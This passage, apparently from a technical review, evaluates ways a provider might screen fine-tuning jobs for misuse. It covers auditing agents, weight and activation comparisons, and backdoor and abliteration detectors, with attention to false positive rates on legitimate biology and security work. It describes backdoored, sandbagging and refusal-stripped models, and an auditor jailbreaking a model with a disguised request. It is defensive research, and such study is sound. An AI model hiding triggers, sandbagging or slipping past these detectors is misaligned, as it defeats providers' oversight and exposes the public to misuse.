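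A second benign score of 9 would have changed the result just as much in the other direction. The false positive rate at that threshold would have been 2%, and the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate would have been about 31%, halfway between 6.2% and 56.2%. This assumes that the researchers interpolated between thresholds, and some of their figures imply that they did. For example, 4.2% of 160 audits is 6.7 audits, so no whole-number threshold could have produced that figure.

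That 4.2% is for the version with every tool except Python. The ability to run code probably didn't raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, because the two versions are almost equal at a 5% false positive rate. More likely, the version without Python gave a score of 10 in a few audits of benign jobs, which left no threshold with a low false positive rate. The ranking of tool sets at 0% and 1% is therefore unreliable. The figures at 5% are steadier. At that rate, the four versions that had the data and either form of the benchmark all caught between 57% and 60% of attacks.

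The simpler set of data, questions and adapted benchmark looks like the better choice for a provider. It caught 45.3% of attacks with no false alarms and had the highest AUROC, and allowing one false alarm hardly changed its detection rate. Its false positive rate could still be above zero after 100 audits without a false alarm, since even that result on 100 independent benign jobs would be consistent with a rate of up to about 3%.

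### Repeated audits of one job

The same auditor can give the same job different scores, because it samples different examples and follows different suspicions each time. One response is to audit the job several times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) points out that language models are well suited to this because many agents can start from an identical state, while a human auditor who has learned the answer cannot repeat the test.

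Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of a job and gave the assessments to an eleventh auditor, which could also read the full transcripts and investigate further. Only the eleventh auditor's score counted. All eleven auditors could only inspect the training data and question the models. This method caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 50.7%, compared with 20.3% for the single audit.

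This is a large improvement, but repeated audits would help much more if their errors were independent. Suppose an auditor flags 56.2% of attacks and 1% of benign jobs, and the provider acts only if at least three of ten audits flag a job. With independent errors, this rule would catch about 98% of attacks and flag about 0.011% of benign jobs. If 5 in 10,000 jobs were attacks, about four-fifths of the jobs it flagged would be attacks.

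But audits of the same job are not independent. Average scores differed greatly between jobs. Among the attacks, the backdoor had one of the highest averages and subliminal learning had the lowest. Repeating an audit averages out chance differences but doesn't remove the auditor's consistent biases. If it always gives protein data a high score, ten audits of a protein laboratory's job will produce ten high scores. If it detects some kinds of attack almost always and others almost never, ten audits will catch about the same share of attacks as one. Something like this may explain why no version caught much more than 60% of attacks, even with five false alarms in 100.

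The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of having ten opinions from the benefit of the eleventh auditor's extra investigation. A plain average of the ten scores would have been a useful comparison, because it takes less compute and is easier to predict.

### Auditor models and cost

The choice of auditor model affects both false positives and detection. With the data and question tools, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 20.3%. Claude was better at getting attacked models to misbehave, but it also gave high scores to more benign jobs. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, gave benign jobs appropriately low scores but mostly failed to expose the attacks.

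The team chose Sonnet 4 over the stronger Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to engage with coded text and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. A provider could face the same refusals on the jobs it most needs to examine, and might need an auditor with those safeguards relaxed.

All three auditors are now well behind the best models. A current model would probably find more attacks, but it might also raise more false alarms. The model tuned on Alpaca refused plainly worded harmful requests much as its base model did. But in one audit, the auditor lightly disguised a request for ways to destroy property, and the tuned model answered while the base model refused. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak a benign model. As auditors improve, a harmful answer will become weaker evidence of an attack, unless the auditor also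 checks how much effort it takes to get the same answer from the base model.

An audit with the data and question tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Reaching the 56.2% detection rate costs more than $1 because the benchmark and the summary add to the cost. Combining ten audits with an eleventh would probably cost at least $11, or 9% of the average job. OpenAI's 2024 figures imply roughly 900 tuned models a day, so single audits would cost about $900 a day and combined audits about $10,000. For a job with only a few dozen short examples, even one audit could cost more than the training.

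### Benign jobs that scored high

The study reprints one final report for each job. The next table compares the five reports on benign jobs with two of the reports on attacks. The middle column shows the share of harmful answers the auditor recorded when it ran the benchmark on the tuned model.

| Job | Harmful answers | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (benign) | 7.33% | 2 |
| HelpSteer (benign) | 2.33% | 3 |
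| Kashmiri (benign) | 7% | 4 |
| Protein and disease (benign) | 7.33% | 6 |
| Educational insecure code (benign) | 1.67% | 6 |
| Subliminal learning (attack) | 4.33% | 6 |
| Insecure code (attack) | 11% | 8 |

None of these reports would trigger an alert at a threshold of 9, including the two on attacks. At a threshold of 6, the detector would catch both attacks but also flag the benign jobs from the protein laboratory and the programming teacher. No threshold could separate the subliminal learning attack from those two jobs, because all three scored 6.

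The protein job had 5,000 examples, each matching a protein sequence with a disease. The auditor found nothing adversarial in the data, but it objected that the fine-tuned model named diseases briefly and confidently where the base model had given a careful analysis, and seemed to invent associations for sequences it had not seen. It also objected that the fine-tuned model analysed a protein's potential as a weapon and its toxicity for biological warfare, when the base model had refused both requests.

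The second complaint was factually correct, because the model had lost refusals in its own subject. Whether that made it hazardous depends on the quality of its analysis, which the auditor did not establish. The first complaint is a reason to doubt that quality, since a model that invents disease associations may invent toxicity ratings too. Yet Egler and colleagues attribute the job's high scores to this first complaint, which concerns medical accuracy. A customer should worry about that, but it has little to do with screening for misuse.

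The benchmark results do not explain the score either. The protein and Alpaca models were both versions of GPT-4.1, and both gave harmful answers 7.33% of the time, compared with 5.33% for the base model in the Alpaca audit. Yet the protein model scored 6 and the Alpaca model scored 2. The difference seems to come from the questions the auditor asked. The protein data pointed to biological weapons as a risk to test for, and nothing in Alpaca's mix of general tasks pointed to a comparable risk.

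In the educational coding job, each of the 6,000 examples showed a user asking for vulnerable code and explaining that it was for a course, research or testing. The auditor reported that the tuned model also wrote vulnerable code in response to ordinary requests, without a warning, while still refusing clearly malicious ones. If so, the auditor's complaint was fair, and the customer would want to know. But writing unsafe code for an unsuspecting developer is a product defect, and it doesn't suggest that the customer was trying to build a weapon. The researchers take a middle view, noting that someone could use such a model to obtain exploits.

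The auditor's report on the Kashmiri job was its most sensible. The tuned model tried to answer questions about bombs, poisons and drugs in Kashmiri instead of refusing them, but its answers were mostly gibberish, as were many of its answers to harmless questions. It still refused harmful requests in English, French and German. The auditor recommended additional safety filters for Kashmiri and gave the job a 4. Its observation was correct, and so was its judgement that the practical danger was small. A detector that only counted missing refusals would have rated this model as much more dangerous.

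By contrast, the auditor gave the subliminal learning job a 6 on thin evidence. The attacked model gave harmful answers 4.33% of the time, slightly less often than its base model at 5.33%, and the auditor noticed that the base model also continued some of the harmful sequences the auditor tried. A reviewer who read this report and the protein report without labels would have good reason to think the protein job was the attack.

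### Content moderation on the same data

The team also ran the attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which labels individual texts as harmful or not. It flagged nothing in most of them. The two datasets it flagged most were built partly from the benign dataset, HelpSteer, where it flags 10.75% of examples. One flagged text was a reflection on death and why people fear it.

In the attack that mixed 1% adversarial examples into HelpSteer data, none of the flagged examples were adversarial. If the tool flagged the HelpSteer part of that file at its usual rate, a reviewer would have read more than 100 harmless texts for every thousand examples in the file. A provider that rejected every file with a flagged example would have stopped this attack only because of false positives. It would also have rejected the customer with plain HelpSteer data and let most of the other attacks through.

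This comparison favours the auditing agent, but the researchers selected attacks whose individual examples look harmless. Moderation might do much better against an attacker who uploads openly harmful text, and it costs very little.

### What 100 audits of five jobs can establish

The study audited five benign jobs 20 times each. The repeated audits show how consistent the auditor is on those jobs, but a provider wants to know how often it would flag benign customers, and for that the sample is still only five jobs. Suppose the auditor would always flag 5% of legitimate jobs and never flag the other 95%. A random sample of five legitimate jobs would include none of the jobs it flags 77% of the time, and 100 audits of that sample would then show no false positives. The provider would discover the problem only after release, when the auditor held up 1 in 20 legitimate jobs.

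The five jobs were not a random sample either. The researchers made the set difficult, but it has only one biology job, one security job and no chemistry jobs, so a provider's own false positive rate could be lower or higher.

The 56.2% detection rate is also an average that weights eight attacks equally. Real attackers would learn which methods work and use those, so the detection rate in practice could fall towards that of the hardest attack to detect. The auditor may also have had an advantage with published attacks. Egler and colleagues suspect that it rated the backdoor so highly because its own training included documents about "sleeper agents", the research name for models with hidden triggers. They failed to distract the auditor with irrelevant training data, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker could succeed.

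The results provide a fair amount of evidence about compliance, some about backdoors whose trigger appears in the training data, and almost none about new hazardous knowledge, which none of the eight attacks was designed to add.

### Later studies

No independent replication appears to have been published, and the newer studies mostly test something different. In several, the agent is given a model known to have a hidden behaviour and has to identify that behaviour. These tests include no clean models, so they cannot measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on one.

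*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 such models and an agent to investigate them. Its main lesson for screening is that better tools don't automatically make a better auditor. Agents often failed to use evidence their tools had found, and how the researchers organised an agent's work mattered as much as the tool. The agents could also find faults that the base model already had, which made it harder to decide what counted as a success. A provider would have the same problem if an auditor attributed a fault in the base model to a customer's fine-tuning job.

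In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the tuned model describe what it had learned. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model. The team trained one adapter across roughly 600 fine-tuned versions of a Llama model, each with a known behaviour, until a version with the adapter attached would report its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to models they had not used to train it.

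Nine of those models had undergone covert attacks that hide harmful exchanges in a code. A second program collected each model's answers to a fixed list of questions, then listed the five behaviours it rated most likely. The list included the true behaviour in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter's output stated that the model would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the code. On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter named the hidden behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

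The 57.8% isn't comparable to the earlier 56.2%, because it counts a list of five guesses as a success if any guess is right. A provider that treated every alarming guess as an alert might flag most of its customers. Shenoy and colleagues do compare true and false reports for one behavior, sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during tests. Reports of sandbagging appeared in 33.0% of answers from two models that sandbag and in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that don't. One such report would roughly double the odds that a model sandbags, while an alert from Egler's agent multiplies the odds of an attack by 56. The comparison models also had other hidden faults, so the rate for ordinary customers remains unknown.

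Agents can also work from a model's internals, which Egler and colleagues recommended as a next step. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an agent given a comparison of the base and tuned models' activations identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the test models. Knowing the purpose would help a reviewer, but a vaccine developer and an attacker could both be fine-tuning a model for "protein biology".

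Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, moved the audit to before training. Their agent reads the dataset and estimates how strongly it would push a model towards a given fault, such as deception or flattery. A statistical model then combines that estimate with how common the fault is and how prone the base model is to it. The study used 17 models and 32 datasets, six of which were benign questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy, law and health.

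On models and datasets it had not seen, the method had an AUROC of 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on a test set balanced between faults that emerged and faults that did not. Much newer models than Sonnet 4 performed close to chance when simply asked for a forecast: GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. The task differs from Egler's because the forecaster predicts which particular fault will grow, and a multiple-choice test decides whether it did. Even so, the near-chance scores are a reason not to assume that a stronger model can read a dataset and foresee the result.

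An accuracy of 69.7% is also far too low for screening. If the error rate were the same for harmful and benign cases, the method would flag about 30% of benign cases, and at a base rate of 5 in 10,000 only about 1 alert in 870 would be true. Chen and colleagues propose it for developers choosing their own training data, where a false alarm means discarding a few examples rather than accusing a customer.

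## Experiments that compare a fine-tuned model with its base

An auditing agent has to guess which questions will expose a dangerous model. A provider can avoid this guesswork by comparing the tuned model's weights or activations with those of its base, but it needs to know what changes harmless training causes. Most researchers have tested their methods on only a few kinds of harmless model, so the false positive rates they found are hard to apply to real customers.

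### From a difference to a risk score

Each layer of a language model contains several matrices, which are tables of weights. To compare weights, the provider subtracts the base model's matrices from the tuned model's. The result, called the update, contains every change the job made. Many jobs train only an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores the change to each matrix as two much thinner matrices, which the provider multiplies together to get the update.

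An update can contain millions or billions of numbers, and the provider has to reduce them to one score. The simplest choice is the update's size, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. But size largely reflects the learning rate and how long the customer trained, so a legitimate business that trains for many epochs could look more dangerous than an attacker who trains for one.

To compare activations, the provider has to run both models on the same prompts, record the intermediate values at a chosen layer and subtract one set from the other. The difference shows only how fine-tuning changed the activations for those prompts, so a backdoor may leave little trace if none of them contains the trigger.

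With either method, the provider also needs the same measurement for models whose training it knows about, because otherwise it can't tell whether a result is high.

### TRACE: fitting an update to two references

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACE, a weight comparison that uses one reference for harmful training and one for non-harmful training. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which the training file contains the answers.) The researchers trained three sets of models from the same base, one to answer harmful requests, one to refuse them, and one to do ordinary tasks. They then averaged the updates in each set. The harmful reference, $\mu_C$, is the average for the first set, and the non-harmful reference, $\mu_N$, is the midpoint of the other two averages.

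To score a customer's update *x*, TRACE finds the mixture of the two references that comes closest to it. It picks amounts *a* and *b*, neither of them negative, that minimise

$$\lVert x - a\,\mu_C - b\,\mu_N \rVert^2$$

The risk score is the harmful reference's share of the fitted amounts (the researchers also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero):

$$s = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

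Suppose each update consists of only two numbers, with a harmful reference of (4, 1) and a non-harmful reference of (1, 3). An update of (2.1, 3.0) is 0.3 times the harmful reference plus 0.9 times the non-harmful one, so its score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25. Doubling the update to (4.2, 6.0) doubles both multipliers and leaves the score at 0.25. TRACE therefore corrects for the size of an update, as long as a larger update points in the same direction.

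The formula also ignores any part of an update that no combination of the references can reproduce. Suppose each update has a third number, which is zero in both references, and the customer's update is (2.1, 3.0, 50). The best fit is still 0.3 and 0.9 and the score is still 0.25, although almost all of the change lies in a direction that neither reference contains. A job in an unfamiliar subject, such as the poultry laboratory's, might produce an update like this, and its score would then depend on a small part of the change.

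Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on four open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights each. They fine-tuned 190 versions of each model on 100 examples apiece, varying the share of harmful examples from 0% to 100%. The score almost always rose with the harmful share, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 (1 would be a perfect match in order). It also rose with actual misbehaviour, measured by the success rate of standard jailbreak attacks. Across 300 models, that rank correlation was between 0.716 and 0.931, depending on the base model.

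Another test of TRACE used pairs of models trained on identical prompts, in the same order and with the same settings, changing only whether the answers to harmful prompts complied or refused. The models that learned to comply scored higher. The score therefore does not depend only on whether the training file contains harmful prompts, which should help a customer who wants a chatbot to refuse more often. The result is less informative about a penetration-testing firm that trains a model to answer requests the base model refuses.

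The next table shows TRACE's AUROC in four tests, averaged over the four base models, with the AUROC of update size alone for comparison.

| Test | Models compared with the harmful ones | TRACE | Update size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data sources and settings as the references | Trained on ordinary tasks | 0.911 | 0.709 |
| Matched pairs | Trained to refuse the same prompts | 0.988 | 0.744 |
| Different source of harmful data | Trained to refuse | 1.000 | 0.643 |
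| Newly written data | Mainly trained to refuse | 1.000 | 0.704 |

TRACE did worst in the test that most resembles a provider's problem. Its near-perfect results come from comparisons with models trained to refuse, and few customers upload training data full of refusals. The fourth test, however, included five purely benign models for each base, which the researchers had tuned on code and mathematics.

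TRACE's AUROC against models trained only on ordinary tasks also rose with the share of harmful examples, from 0.718 at 1% to 0.843 at 2%, 0.995 at 5% and 1.000 from 10% upwards. Each job had 100 examples, so 1% is a single harmful example, and some of those jobs may have done little damage for TRACE to detect.

Bao and colleagues do not report a detection rate at a low false positive rate, and their samples are too small to give a useful one. At harmful shares up to 10%, they had ten benign models per base, or 40 in all. Even if 40 independent benign jobs produced no false alerts, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, a provider screening 10,000 benign jobs would get about 700 false alerts.

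The benign models also had little variety, as their tasks were general chat, school mathematics problems and short programming exercises. In a larger test, the team used 10,000 examples per job from 13 public sources, including scientific tasks, tables and several languages, and replaced up to 10% of them with harmful examples. The score still closely followed the share of harmful examples on both base models. But that test had only three benign models per base, and each was tuned on the whole mixture, whereas a customer in biology or chemistry would tune on one subject.

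All of these results concern compliance. On models with a backdoor that produced toxic answers, TRACE's AUROC was 0.232, so it usually scored the backdoored model below the clean one. Adding a third reference made from 24 backdoored models per base raised this to 0.721. It also lowered the AUROC on ordinary tasks from 0.911 to 0.875, so adding references for new attacks can make a detector less accurate on the tasks it already handled.

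### CANARY: comparing activations

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes an activation comparison that needs no harmful examples. The provider first trains a sparse autoencoder on the base model. This small network represents the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. A feature might correspond to a topic or a kind of punctuation.

The provider then sends 10 to 30 prompts to the base and tuned models, records the activations in a middle layer at the end of each prompt, and subtracts one model's activations from the other's. The autoencoder converts each difference into features. CANARY removes the features that Parekh associates with writing style, converts the rest back into an activation difference, sums the squares of its values, and averages over the prompts to get a score. A high score means the job changed something other than style.

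In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on medical advice, some of it harmful. CANARY's AUROC was 1.000 at every share of harmful advice from 1% to 20%. On three of the four models Parekh tried, the AUROC was at least 0.95 when 5% of the data was harmful.

Parekh also ran two controls on the small Qwen model to check whether any unusual training would raise the score. One taught the model a harmless legal persona, and the other trained it on random tokens. CANARY could not distinguish either model from one with ordinary tuning (AUROC of about 0.5 in both cases). These controls are sensible, but a persona is largely a manner of speaking, and CANARY is designed to filter out style. A job that teaches virology would be a harder test because it changes subject matter, which the filter is meant to keep.

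Parekh set CANARY's threshold at the average score of clean models plus two standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean models will exceed that threshold, which explains the reported false positive rate of below 2.5%. The rate holds for customers only if their models' scores have the same distribution as those of Parekh's clean models, which were fine-tuned on benign medical advice with the same settings as the harmful models.

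CANARY did much worse when Bao and colleagues adapted it for their comparison with TRACE. Its AUROC was 0.676 against models trained on ordinary tasks, 0.661 on the matched pairs, and 0.734 and 0.727 in the other two tests. With 1% harmful data, where Parekh had reported perfect separation, its AUROC was 0.548 against ordinary fine-tuning.

The cause of the drop is unclear. Bao and colleagues found no official code and rebuilt the method from its description. They also used larger models, a wider range of harmful requests and one fixed set of 30 prompts, whereas Parekh had used prompts on the subject of the training data. A faithful version might have done better, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own. But a provider would also have to rebuild CANARY for larger models and more varied data, so Parekh's AUROC of 1.000 is a poor guide to the result a provider would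 get.

### Error rates per request and per model

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of its base to monitor individual requests. The method finds the few directions in which the weight change most strongly affects a layer's output. For each request, it checks whether the model's activations lie unusually far along one of these directions, relative to its activations on a calibration set of harmless prompts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the method stopped up to 100% of requests containing a backdoor's trigger, with a false positive rate below 1%.

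That 1% is a share of requests, so a provider can't infer from it how many benign jobs the method would flag. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 1.73% for a monitor that detects hijacked tool use, but this has the same limitation because it is a share of legitimate tool calls.

Bao and colleagues also turned *Watch the Weights* into a score for a whole model by comparing the model's main directions with those of their harmful and harmless references. The score's AUROC was between 0.566 and 0.661. They had to change which matrices the method examines, because the original uses parts of the model that their LoRA jobs never trained. A provider could create the same mismatch by choosing a detector and then offering customers a training option that doesn't change the matrices the detector examines.

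Activation-difference methods produce a separate result for each model. In the version mentioned earlier, in which an agent tries to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning, researchers average the difference between the two models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. They translate that average into words and use it to push the model's answers further in the same direction. The agent reads the results and describes what the job taught the model, and a second language model grades the description. The grade measures how well the agent described the job, so it isn't a false positive rate.

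A readable difference may also come from harmless training. Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights. For each backdoor, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One weight-based method ranked the trigger first or second among all candidate tokens, provided the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data, but it ranked the trigger just as highly for the controls.

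The method found what the model had learned to read, whether or not reading it did any harm. The second apparent success came after a LoRA job had taught a model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. The comparison picked out words associated with refusal, but the controls showed that this was not specific to the backdoor. Both results would have looked like detections if the fine-tuned models had been compared only with their base.

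### A test on 37 public models

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tested a detector for models without refusals. People who publish "uncensored" models often make them by abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing. The benign models in the test were ones that other people had made and published, which is much closer to a provider's situation than tuning one model several times on the same dataset.

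The detector combines two measurements, the first of which compares activations. Hurtado took 500 pairs of prompts, each pairing a harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, and found the direction in the base model's activations that best separated the two kinds. The detector measures how far apart the harmful and harmless prompts lie along that direction in the suspect model and divides by the same distance in the base. A result near 1 means that the suspect model still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a result near 0 suggests that someone has removed its refusals.

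The other measurement borrows from *Watch the Weights*. It asks how much of the update lies in a single direction:

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the update along one of its independent directions, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. If the strengths are 9, 3 and 3, the strongest direction accounts for 81/99 of the sum of squares, or 82%. Abliteration usually removes one direction, so it gives a value near 1. Hurtado averaged this measurement over the middle layers, put both measurements on a common scale and added them, so that a model with a small activation gap and a concentrated update gets a high score.

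The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the activation gap and 0.90 for the weight measurement. At the threshold Hurtado chose, it caught 53 of 57 uncensored models and flagged 5 of 37 benign ones.

| Kind of benign model | Models | Flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on instructions | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Merged from several models | 9 | 2 | 22% |
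| Instruction-tuned releases | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 37 | 5 | 14% |

A merge combines the weights of existing models, which a customer doesn't do by uploading a training file. The 3 in 26 figure is therefore more relevant to a tuning service than the total, though with so few models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 29%.

Hurtado also tested each family of models (Llama or Gemma, for instance) with a threshold set using all the other families. The detection rate was 90% and the false positive rate was 11%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 22%. If 5 jobs in 10,000 were malicious, a detector with those rates would produce about 1,100 false alerts and 4.5 true ones, so about 1 alert in 245 would be correct.

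The auditing agent's false positive rate of 1% is much lower than Hurtado's, but it came from only five benign models, compared with 37 for Hurtado's. The agent may be better, but we can't tell from these two rates, because a detector tested on a wider range of benign models has more chances to fail.

Some of the false positives may also be models that had lost refusals. Hurtado classified models as benign by how their makers had produced them, so the label reflects the customer's intent more than the safety of the result. Ordinary tuning can weaken refusals, and in a separate check on six fully fine-tuned Qwen models, the weight measurement stayed high as the model became uncensored.

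The false positive rate may be an underestimate in other respects, because the set contained no models trained to refuse more. When Hurtado used such training to restore an abliterated model's refusals, the weight measurement stayed at its maximum of 1. A school that trains a chatbot to be stricter could therefore raise its score, although the activation measurement should partly offset this.

The detection rate is harder to apply to customer tuning than the false positive rate is. A customer of a hosted service usually supplies data and cannot edit the weights directly, so a malicious job might not leave the concentrated update that abliteration leaves. The method also needs the true base model, which a provider already has if it ran the training. Hurtado's intended user, a platform that receives models from strangers, may not have it.

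### Two clean models with a lower learning rate

The settings of a harmless fine-tuning job can cause a false positive even if its data don't. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searches for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method calculates how strongly the fine-tuning update acts on each token in the vocabulary and looks for a token with an unusually large effect.

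Khilar trained several clean models and measured the same effect in the differences between them to establish what is usual. This step is essential because the updates to two unrelated clean models affected largely the same tokens most, with a correlation of 0.78. Most of the raw signal came from the base model they shared. The detector therefore expresses each token's effect in standard deviations above the clean average and takes the largest value across tokens and layers. It flags the model if that value exceeds the highest one from clean models that were not used to set the standard.

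Khilar's models had 360 million to 500 million weights and learned to answer questions about capital cities. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The detector flagged every backdoored model and, at first, no clean ones.

Khilar then tested models with no backdoor that were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step. Two of them scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, although a lower learning rate is an ordinary, rather cautious choice.

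A smaller update looks more suspicious, probably because the detector compares the suspect with another clean fine-tuned model, not directly with the base. Suppose that ordinary clean training moves the weights by between 7 and 9 units in some shared direction, and that the comparison model moved by 8. A suspect trained in the ordinary way would then differ from the comparison model by at most 1 unit. A model trained at a quarter of the learning rate might move by only 2 units, so it would differ by 6. The detector would then register the comparison model's ordinary training as an anomaly in the suspect.

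Khilar fixed this by rescaling each model's update to the typical size for clean models at every place the detector reads, before subtracting. In the example, the 2 becomes 8 and the difference disappears. With rescaling, the detector flagged none of the six clean models in the test, down from two, and still flagged all the backdoored ones.

Rescaling is easy and worth copying, but six models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Zero false alerts among six independent models is consistent with a true rate of up to 39%. All six also shared a task, so the experiment did not test the detector on other subjects. Rescaling corrects for the size of an update but not its direction, which a customer's unusual data may also change.

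### Why a rate from one training recipe may not carry over

Researchers usually hold the training recipe fixed, including the learning rate, the number of epochs, the dataset size and which weights are trained, so that harmful and harmless models differ only in their data. This is a good way to test whether a detector responds to harm, but it also makes the harmless models unusually alike. Their scores therefore lie close together, and a threshold just above them appears to avoid false positives.

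Suppose clean models from one recipe have an average score of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 12 would flag about 2.3% of them. If a fifth of customers use a different recipe that raises their average to 11.5, the same threshold would flag about 31% of those customers' jobs, and the overall false positive rate would be about 8%. In 10,000 benign jobs, false alerts would rise from about 230 to 800, and most would involve customers who differ only in their settings.

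Bao and colleagues tested training recipes more thoroughly than the other studies did. They trained 756 models, changing the learning rate, the number of training steps and two LoRA settings one at a time. Jobs with more harmful data still scored higher, and each recipe's results had a correlation of at least 0.993 with those of the standard recipe. But the scores shifted between recipes, which matters to a provider that applies one threshold to all its customers, though not for ranking jobs that use the same recipe.

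Bao and colleagues say their experiment included 108 models with no harmful data, 96 of them trained with non-standard settings. Counting how many of those 96 exceeded a threshold set on the standard recipe would directly estimate the false positive rate for non-standard settings. They report the correlations instead.

Providers are well placed to correct for training settings because they run the training and know which settings were used. They could keep a set of clean models for each common combination. Matching the data is harder. Pallakonda and colleagues describe a weight audit for backdoored agents that requires a benign model trained with the same recipe as the suspect model. In their experiments, the benign model learned from the same conversations as the backdoored one, without the poisoned copies. A provider doesn't have a clean copy of a customer's dataset, and if it could identify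 the malicious examples well enough to make one, it would have little need for the audit.

A false positive rate measured on one base model also may not hold on another. Khilar cites a detector of poisoned adapters whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion, and whose thresholds did not transfer. Several of the tests above used models smaller than either, so a provider would have to measure its false positive rate again whenever it added a new base model.

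The choice of what counts as an alert can change the false-positive rate even more. In Tanveer's *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and labelled the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious". Counting only "backdoored" as an alert would produce no false positives but miss one attack. Counting "suspicious" too would catch all five attacks but also flag every clean model. Tanveer ran this test on the models used to develop the scanner, so neither result predicts how it would perform on new ones.

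### The benign models in each test

The next table compares the four tests that come closest to screening whole models.

| Study | Target | Benign models | False positive rate per model | Biology, chemistry or security jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues (TRACE) | Compliance with harmful requests | Chat, school mathematics and basic code; 40 in the comparison at low harmful shares | None reported | No specialist jobs; some scientific tasks in a larger mixture |
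| Parekh (CANARY) | Harmful medical advice in the training data | Benign medical advice, a legal persona and random tokens | Below 2.5%, assumed from the threshold | Medical advice only |
| Hurtado | Removed refusals | 37 public models: 26 fine-tuned, 9 merged, 2 instruction-tuned releases | 14%, or 11% on families left out when setting the threshold | Subjects not stated |
| Khilar | Backdoor triggers | 6 small models tuned on capital-city questions | 2 of 6, then 0 of 6 after rescaling | None |

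Apart from Khilar's 2 of 6 before rescaling, the highest false positive rate comes from the most varied set of models. One would expect this if the other benign sets were too easy, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove that variety caused it. None of the four reports a false positive rate for specialist work in biology, chemistry or security, though Egler and colleagues' much smaller set did include one protein job and one on insecure code.

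None of these experiments tested whether a comparison can detect newly learned hazardous knowledge; they looked for lost refusals, harmful answers and backdoors. The closest evidence comes from the activation-difference work, which included models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. It suggests that a comparison can reveal what subject a job taught, but not why the customer wanted it. If a vaccine developer and an attacker trained on the same papers, their updates might be almost identical, and no threshold on the difference from the base model could then separate them.

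## Why legitimate biology, chemistry and security tuning triggers alerts

A vaccine developer's fine-tuning job can look dangerous for three reasons. Its data may share words and facts with hazardous material, which tends to mislead detectors that read the training file. The training may change the model's internals in much the same directions as harmful training would, which tends to mislead detectors that compare weights or activations. It may also weaken the model's refusals, which tends to mislead detectors that test the tuned model with prompts. All three can happen in a single virology job, so a second detector may repeat the first one's mistake.

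### Shared words and facts

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) shows how much specialist knowledge is useful for both legitimate work and weapons development. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions that estimates how much a model knows about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. To avoid publishing dangerous information, specialists wrote questions about its precursors, its components and closely related topics. One topic is the engineering of viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Gene therapy depends on them, so a gene-therapy company could hardly avoid the subject in its training data.

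Li and colleagues also trained two open-weight models to lose their hazardous knowledge of biology and security. They specified what the models should forget using keywords, including "penetration testing", which is also a legal profession. In one model, Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model kept its knowledge of college-level biology and computer science but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security.

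This suggests that hazardous and introductory material are hard to separate, even for a method designed to do so. Some of the damage may have occurred because the method's examples of knowledge to keep came from general encyclopedia text and so included no harmless virology. The researchers did not try the method on chemistry because they were less sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

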